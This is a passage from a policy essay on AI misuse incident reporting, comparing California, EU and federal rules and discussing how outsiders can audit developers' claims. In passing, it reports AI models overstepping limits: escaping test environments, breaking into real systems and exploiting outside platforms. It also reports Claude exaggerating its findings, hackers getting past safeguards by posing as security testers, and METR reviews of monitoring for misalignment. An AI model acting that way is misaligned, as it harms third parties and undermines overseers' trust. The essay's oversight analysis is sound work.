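| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
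| What the public gets about incidents | Nothing directly; a yearly summary goes to the legislature and governor from 2027 | Yearly reports from the new office | No routine publication of individual reports |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European definition of a serious incident is far wider than California's. It covers any incident in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The act sets no minimum number of victims and no minimum loss.

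The definition still fits misuse awkwardly. It begins with "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", which better describes a chatbot that gives lethal medical advice than one that competently writes a fraudulent email. A developer could argue that its system worked normally and that the criminal caused the harm. The words "directly or indirectly" weaken that argument. But a fraud victim who never learns that a model was involved cannot alert the developer or the AI Office to the incident.

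Signatories of the code also promise to monitor their models after release. The code suggests collecting user feedback, providing channels for reporting problems, searching public forums and known malware, and gathering information about breaches of a model's usage restrictions. Of all these rules, this commitment comes closest to a duty to gather data on misuse. Signatories use the results in the risk assessments they give the AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

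### Three cases

Cases in Anthropic's September threat report show how the definitions work in practice. Only Anthropic has the full facts, so the answers below are based on what it published.

| Case | Reportable in California? | Reportable in the EU? | Would the public learn of it through the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft: hackers stole more than 300,000 identity records and mail records from at least eight organisations | No | Perhaps, to the AI Office | No |
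| Fraud: dating apps deceived at least 25,000 people with AI personas | No | Probably not | No |
| Biology: a researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments | No | Not as a serious incident | No |

The data theft was too small to meet California's threshold. SB 53 counts intangible property, so stolen data could in principle contribute to the $1 billion required. But if the identity records were the whole loss, each would have to be worth more than about $3,300, and the thefts from different organisations would probably count as separate incidents. A lawyer could argue over whether the operator's light supervision was "meaningful" human oversight, but that would matter only if there had been deaths, injuries or a much larger loss.

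In the EU, the same theft might count as a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights, because data protection is one of those rights and the group's targets were mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The developer would first have to know which victims were in the EU and what the hackers took from them. Copying files does not disrupt critical infrastructure, so the shortest deadline in the code would not apply.

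SB 53 includes fraud, which it calls theft by false pretense. The dating apps came fairly close to meeting one part of the definition, since Claude wrote the messages and no person approved each one. But people designed and ran the business and handled the video calls. The victims would also have had to lose an average of more than $40,000 each for total losses to reach $1 billion. A duty to report to the European AI Office is unlikely because the paying users Anthropic describes were in the United States. If the victims had been European, the duty would depend on whether many moderate losses add up to serious harm to property, which the EU AI Act does not specify.

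The biology case is potentially the most dangerous of the three but the furthest from being an incident, because nothing is known to have happened outside the conversations. Under SB 53, weapons work matters mainly for the framework and the risk assessments, in which a large developer has to consider whether its models could give expert-level help. If this researcher had released a virus, the developer would have had to report it once the outbreak became a catastrophe. In the EU, a company that follows the code should consider such a case in its risk assessment, and the AI Office might learn about it that way.

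From January, New York's definitions would probably lead to the same conclusions as California's. The public knows about all three cases because Anthropic chose to publish them.

California and the EU differ most in how they treat violence. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 victims, and the attack would not have qualified even with that many, because ChatGPT did none of the three things in the definition. Under the European rules, a single death would qualify if the model had indirectly led to it, but the families and OpenAI are likely to dispute in court whether ChatGPT did so.

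### Proposed changes

California began to revise its rules within a year. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, cites "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons" as part of the reason for the order. It asks officials how to widen the definition of critical safety incidents, but only to include a range of incidents in which developers lose control of their models. This change would not require developers to report the bioweapon attempts.

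The officials' recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them, listing more incident reporting, state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power to order emergency shutdowns. It cites dozens of cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If legislators base the new definition on those cases, developers would have to report another Hugging Face break-in but would still not have to report any of the three cases above.

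The Carnegie study, published eight days earlier, defends the basic design of SB 53. Because companies know most about the risks, the law relies on them to choose their own precautions and publish the evidence, and gives the government some means of verifying it. The study calls the law "a critical first step" and says California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also says the state still has to make an important choice about how to sort incoming reports. That choice will matter much more if the definition widens, because an office that receives thousands of reports a year needs specialists to decide which ones to read first.

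According to the study's disclosures, one writer has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. Another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. They finished their work on the study before moving, and their experience is useful, but the group has close ties to both the regulator and the companies it oversees.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* proposes larger changes. Developers would have to report near misses, preserve specified data and fix the failures they find, and sufficiently serious events would require independent investigations. The brief notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about Hugging Face, but that EU rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons between developers. It was written with misbehaving AI agents in mind, but reporting near misses would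 be just as useful for misuse, and the bird flu case is a good example of a near miss. The requirement to preserve data is harder to apply to misuse, because the data are people's conversations. Limiting it to accounts that a developer has already banned for serious misuse would avoid storing everyone else's.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

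| Proposal | Distinctive feature | What it could add on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | A federal body that could compare evidence from several developers |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | A chance to demand evidence about earlier models' misuse before approving the next one |
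| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Evaluators who could examine misuse records, if their mandate includes them |

The possibilities in the last column depend on how Congress words the bills and how the regulator uses its powers. Testing and approval deal with what a model might do, so a regulator could carry out both without seeing a count of the frauds committed with it. The liability in the SAFE AI Act concerns actions the developer did not intend a model to take by itself, which fits the Hugging Face break-in much better than a person using a model to write scam emails.

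The White House has acted faster than Congress, but its measures have less legal force. In October 2026 its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and Hoefer reports that an official is designing a process for this. The task force's interest includes hacks and jailbreaks. But the voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published the same month covers agents that break their operator's controls on their own initiative, and excludes cases caused primarily by an attacker's instructions. It would therefore not cover someone jailbreaking a model to write malware.

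### How wide should the duty be?

There are practical reasons to keep the reporting duty narrow. Anthropic issued an average of about 63,000 bans a day in the first half of 2026. If developers had to report every ban, no state office could read all the reports, and the few that mattered would be lost among those about resellers and spammers. Developers also rarely see the harm that misuse causes, so a low threshold based on losses would make them guess whether a case met it. A duty that begins when a company discovers misuse also gives it a reason not to look, and that reason becomes stronger as more discoveries become reportable.

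Companies also worry about lawsuits. Hoefer explains that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Wider duties may also favour the largest companies. When OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before, an executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez said that competitors might be less able to absorb the cost. OpenAI was asking for monitoring and security during a model's development, which would cost much more than reporting misuse that a company has already investigated.

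The argument against SB 53's threshold is that it excludes nearly all the misuse people experience. The FBI says Americans lost roughly $893 million to AI-related crime in 2025. Even if a single fraud had caused that entire loss, it would have fallen short of the $1 billion threshold. Most fraud causes many small losses, which a definition based on one very large incident cannot cover.

The threshold also works badly for the rare disasters it was written for. SB 53 requires a report only after people have died or been seriously injured. By then the police and hospitals will know about the attack, and the report will mainly add information about the model's role. The state would benefit most from hearing about a failed attempt to make a biological weapon, while it can still investigate the person responsible and warn other developers.

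These objections seem stronger than the case for the present threshold, but they don't justify reporting every ban. The law should treat common misuse and rare attempts differently. Legislators would learn far more about fraud and ordinary hacking from yearly statistics than from individual reports, and yearly statistics would not overwhelm the office that receives them. Developers should confidentially report each credible attempt at a mass-casualty weapon and each intrusion into critical infrastructure, even if the attempt failed. They would then have to judge how serious an attempt was, which their investigators already do when they decide whom to ban.

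Companies that fear lawsuits will write the shortest reports the law allows, so legislators would still have to address that fear. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reporting. One version would stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them prove the same facts from the company's other records. A developer could then be frank with the state without being worse off, but the report would not shield it from liability for the failure.

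## How can outsiders check what developers say?

A report required by law can still be false. The developer that describes misuse of its model also chooses the cases, owns the conversations and may gain or lose customers depending on what it reports. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. This gives it more reason to look safe to investors, although investors can also sue a company that misleads them.

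### Selective disclosure

Selective disclosure means publishing the favourable facts and leaving out the rest. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that readers' suspicion of silence can discourage it. Suppose every developer knows what share of fraud attempts its safeguards catch, and none can lie about the figure. The developer with the best rate publishes it. Readers then assume that the silent developers have worse rates, so the best of those gains by publishing too. This continues until only the developer with the worst rate has no reason to publish, and readers take silence as a sign of a poor rate.

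The argument fails if readers don't know whether a company has the figure at all. The accounting researcher Ronald Dye published a model of this in 1985, and a simple version fits misuse well. Suppose detection rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, but only half of developers have measured theirs. Let x be the rate that readers assume for a silent company. A developer that has measured a rate below x does better by keeping quiet. The silent companies are then the half that never measured, whose average rate is 1/2, and a further x/2 of all companies that are hiding a bad result, whose average is x/2. So:

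x = (1/2 × 1/2 + x/2 × x/2) / (1/2 + x/2)

This simplifies to x² + 2x − 1 = 0, which gives x ≈ 0.41. A developer that has measured its detection rate and found that it catches less than 41% of fraud can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one that hasn't measured. If nine in ten developers had measured, the cut-off would fall to about 24%. Requiring developers to measure their detection rate, or at least to say whether they have, would therefore make silence more informative, even if they didn't have to publish the result.

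In practice, if a threat report has no cases of election interference, for example, the developer may have found none, not looked, or found some and left them out. Developers can also exaggerate, though the economists' argument assumes they don't.

### Are threat reports advertising?

Critics complain that outsiders can't verify threat reports and that the reports serve as advertising. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and that the model had done 80–90% of the work. The company published no indicators of compromise, so security teams couldn't search their own records for the attack. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others objected. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. Meta had its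 own open models to defend, but the complaint about missing evidence was fair.

An accurate threat report can still be good advertising for the developer. A customer who reads that spies used a model for most of an operation learns that the model is powerful and that the developer is alert enough to catch them.

The best reply is that companies also disclose failures of their own that pure advertising would have left out. In the November case, Anthropic disclosed that the hackers got Claude's help by posing as security testers, and that Claude exaggerated its findings and claimed to have login details that didn't work. Its September 2026 report includes the dating-app personas that carried on after recognising the harm. But the company chooses which failures to admit, and a few modest admissions make the rest of a report more believable.

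### Checking the cases

Other companies can compare the domains and network addresses in a threat report with their own records. If a bank finds the lookalike address from the building-firm fraud in its logs, or a security company has already linked it to other scams, the address was real and somebody used it. The match doesn't establish that a model wrote the emails, because a fake website leaves the same traces whether or not one did. That evidence has to come from the conversations with the model, or from another developer whose model the same people used.

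Two companies' findings also support each other less if one tipped off the other, as OpenAI did with Anthropic over the Kenyan accounts. Each company had its own logs, but Anthropic already knew what to look for. Reports should state who found a case first. A developer can prove when it had the evidence by depositing a cryptographic hash of it with an outsider on the day it bans the accounts. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that doesn't reveal its contents. If a security company publishes the same domains three months later, the developer can release the file, and anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed since the deposit.

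None of this helps with cases that the developer left out. Somebody has to look for those in a sample that the developer didn't choose.

### Checking the counts

An auditor who can read conversations could repeat the developer's own random audits, and so estimate prevalence without relying on the company's figures for its classifier's errors. The outsider's contribution is control over which conversations go into the sample and how reviewers label them:

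1. The developer fixes a list of all conversations in the period, including those it has flagged.
2. The auditor then draws the sample at random, too late for anyone to tidy the list.
3. Reviewers label each conversation without knowing whether the developer flagged it.
4. The auditor compares the labels and publishes the rate of disagreement.

If an auditor checked 400 accounts that a developer had banned for fraud and disagreed with 40 of the bans, the estimated share of doubtful bans would be about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 13%. This estimate would be a far better guide to wrongful bans than the number of successful appeals.

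Records missing from the list are harder to find. In a financial audit, checking a firm's recorded invoices can expose false ones, but finding unrecorded invoices requires another source, such as delivery notes. Similarly, an auditor of misuse could compare the number of conversations on the list with billing records or with the number of answers the servers produced. The auditor would still be unable to examine conversations under zero data retention.

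Developers can miss records by honest mistake, and preparing records for an outsider can expose the gap. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Nobody was misusing the models. The company first did a quick scan of about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth in a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

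### Planted test cases

A random sample will hardly ever contain the rarest misuse, so an auditor can plant examples. Testers open accounts under invented identities, behave like scammers or hackers, and record how many of the accounts the developer catches and how long it takes. The team that investigates misuse must not know which accounts are fake.

A fairly small test can expose a bad safeguard. If the developer caught 18 of 30 planted fraudsters, its estimated detection rate for such cases would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 77%. If it caught all 30, the true rate would probably be above 90%, since a developer with a 90% rate would catch all 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

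Tests with planted cases show only how well a developer catches cases like those. Real criminals may, for example, use old stolen accounts that look more trustworthy than the testers' new ones. The auditor should therefore vary the skill and method of the simulated misuse, and publish the results for each kind of case separately. Someone senior at the company also needs a sealed list of the fake accounts, because a planted threat of violence could otherwise lead the police to visit someone. For biology, testers can ask for things that should trigger the safeguards but would be useless for making a weapon.

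Researchers who test AI systems without permission risk a ban or a lawsuit. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which would legally protect outside evaluators who test in good faith. There is some evidence that invited testers find real problems. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot stress test.

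### METR's October review

An outsider can also read the full version of a report that the public sees only in part. The most instructive example from 2026 concerned misalignment, not misuse. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July.

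The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the researchers made minor changes in response to its comments but did not change their conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

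That last finding matters most for misuse. A developer can publish an accurate summary of its monitoring, remove the examples for good security reasons, and leave readers with too favourable an impression. Someone who sees the frauds that a classifier missed can tell whether they were ingenious or obvious, which a percentage doesn't show. So a reviewer of misuse claims should ask for examples of failures first.

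The review also gives reason for caution about ratings, because two people can agree that a risk is low for different reasons. How long the rating stays accurate depends on those reasons. If a developer sees little AI-assisted hacking because its model is bad at hacking, the next model could change that within weeks, whereas the rating might still hold if the reason is strong safeguards.

By November, METR had much more information. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI that speeds up AI research, drew on the private report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote on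 this subject. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. The public sentence sounded much surer than the company was, though it wasn't false.

The same thing could easily happen with misuse. A developer might publish the sentence "We found no evidence of successful weapons work" while keeping private a page about three worrying cases that investigators couldn't resolve. A reviewer who isn't allowed to describe the cases can still say whether the public sentence is a fair summary of the private page.

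More access brought more redaction. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Any reviewer of misuse claims should insist on the same right, because without it readers can't tell whether a review has been censored.

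In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing has come too early, because AI companies don't make the kind of structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra is writing about loss of control, which has no settled methods of measurement. The problem is less severe for misuse, where an auditor can check a ban count, a retention period or the median time to a ban. But an auditor can do little with a claim that safeguards are "robust", so developers who want credit for an audit will have to make claims specific enough to be proved wrong.

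### Employees and indexes

Whistleblowers can reveal decisions that a sample of conversations would not show. If a manager cancelled a search for fraud because the results would look bad, or overruled investigators who wanted to call the police, only insiders would know. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's debate over the Tumbler Ridge account came from reporting on what its employees argued.

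An employee usually sees only part of the evidence, though, and may have a grievance. Leaking a conversation also violates the privacy of the user who wrote it. It would be better if employees could go to a regulator that could demand the rest of the record. The whistleblower rules in SB 53 are a start, but they centre on catastrophic risk. An employee who knew that a developer had understated the use of its AI for ordinary fraud would probably have to rely on California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking, but understating fraud in a voluntary report may not be illegal.

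Indexes score companies on how much they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a Stanford-led yearly ranking, found that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about subjects such as the use of models after release and the effects of that use.

The researchers had added new questions, including some on usage data and monitoring, and had scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the 18-point fall doesn't show that the same companies hid that much more. The weakness on usage and impact is better established, because Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says many of the opaque areas have been opaque for three years. The nine American companies scored higher on average than the four others, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation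 Model Transparency Index* traces the gap to disclosures about usage data, impact after release and accountability.

Another review is more directly relevant to misuse. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes how Partnership on AI examined more than 150 documents to assess 13 providers' progress, including in reporting incidents and violations of their policies.

These rankings can embarrass companies into publishing and show which ones publish nothing. But researchers who work from public documents can only score whether a developer published a figure, so a developer that invented its ban count would earn the same point as one that counted honestly. An index could give an extra point for figures that a named outsider has checked.

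### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside checks, SB 813 and AB 1405. The details below come from the text of the first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) and the official digest of the second (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must set up | A way to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks | A public registry of AI auditors, where anyone can report misconduct |
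| Deadline | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or carry out covered audits |
| Independence | The assessed company may pay market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result | Auditors can't seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, or have interests that would impair their objectivity |
| Reports | A yearly account of methods, governance and funding for the state and the legislature | A signed report for the audited company |
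| Penalties | Suspension or loss of the designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, and SB 813 is explicit about this. A developer might still want an audit, because SB 813 lets a court hearing a claim of harm consider it, though the audit doesn't decide the case.

The public may not learn much from these audits. The yearly accounts under SB 813 describe how an organisation works, not what it found at a particular company, and the signed report under AB 1405 goes to the audited company. The laws also define a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. California doesn't require developers to publish prevalence or detection rates, so an audit of those figures probably wouldn't count as a covered audit.

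Business groups thought California was moving too early. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 because AI auditing has no objective standards, and warned that a registry without them would "breed distrust". A supporter replied that businesses couldn't work without audited accounts. The Chamber had a point about standards. SB 813 partly addresses it by having the state convene working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing companies. But standards for financial audits also developed through practice, and the first AI audits will have to go ahead even though they will be poor.

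The timetable now also looks slow for developers. California's Governor Newsom has ordered agencies to fast-track both laws, and the recommendations he published in November would require independent verification throughout a model's training, development and use. If legislators adopt them soon, developers could have to find verifiers before the state has designated any.

### Independence and private data

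An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the developer can hire someone else next year. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for ratings of their own securities. California could reduce the problem by collecting fees from all large developers and assigning the auditors itself.

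The prospect of a job with the developer could also bias an auditor. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law covers only the period of the audit, so an auditor could apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends. A long ban would make auditors harder to recruit, because a few companies employ many of the field's experts, but a year seems reasonable.

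Outside evaluators can also depend on developers for access and have social ties to their staff. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would get this access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

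METR's October review is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, since METR's staff harshly criticized Anthropic's evidence and Anthropic let their comments stand. The comparison with bank supervisors is still wrong, because Anthropic could have vetoed the review, and nobody knows whether it would have done so if METR had concluded that the risk was high. Voluntary access is very useful for learning what to ask for, but the public can't depend on access unless a law guarantees it.

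Audits of misuse raise a privacy problem that METR's reviews mostly avoided, because the evidence consists of customers' conversations. Someone who told Claude about an illness didn't expect a stranger from an auditing firm to read the conversation. Thieves could also steal conversations from the auditor, so SB 813 sensibly lists lapses in cybersecurity as a reason to suspend a designation.

Planted cases are the least intrusive check because they involve only the testers' own conversations. Auditors should use them wherever they can, and read real conversations only to check how common misuse is and to look for wrongful bans. They could do this on the developer's premises, with names and account details removed and every conversation they open logged. They would take away only their labels. The sample should be no larger than the question requires. Before the audit begins, the developer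 should tell its users that an outsider may read a small random selection of what they write.
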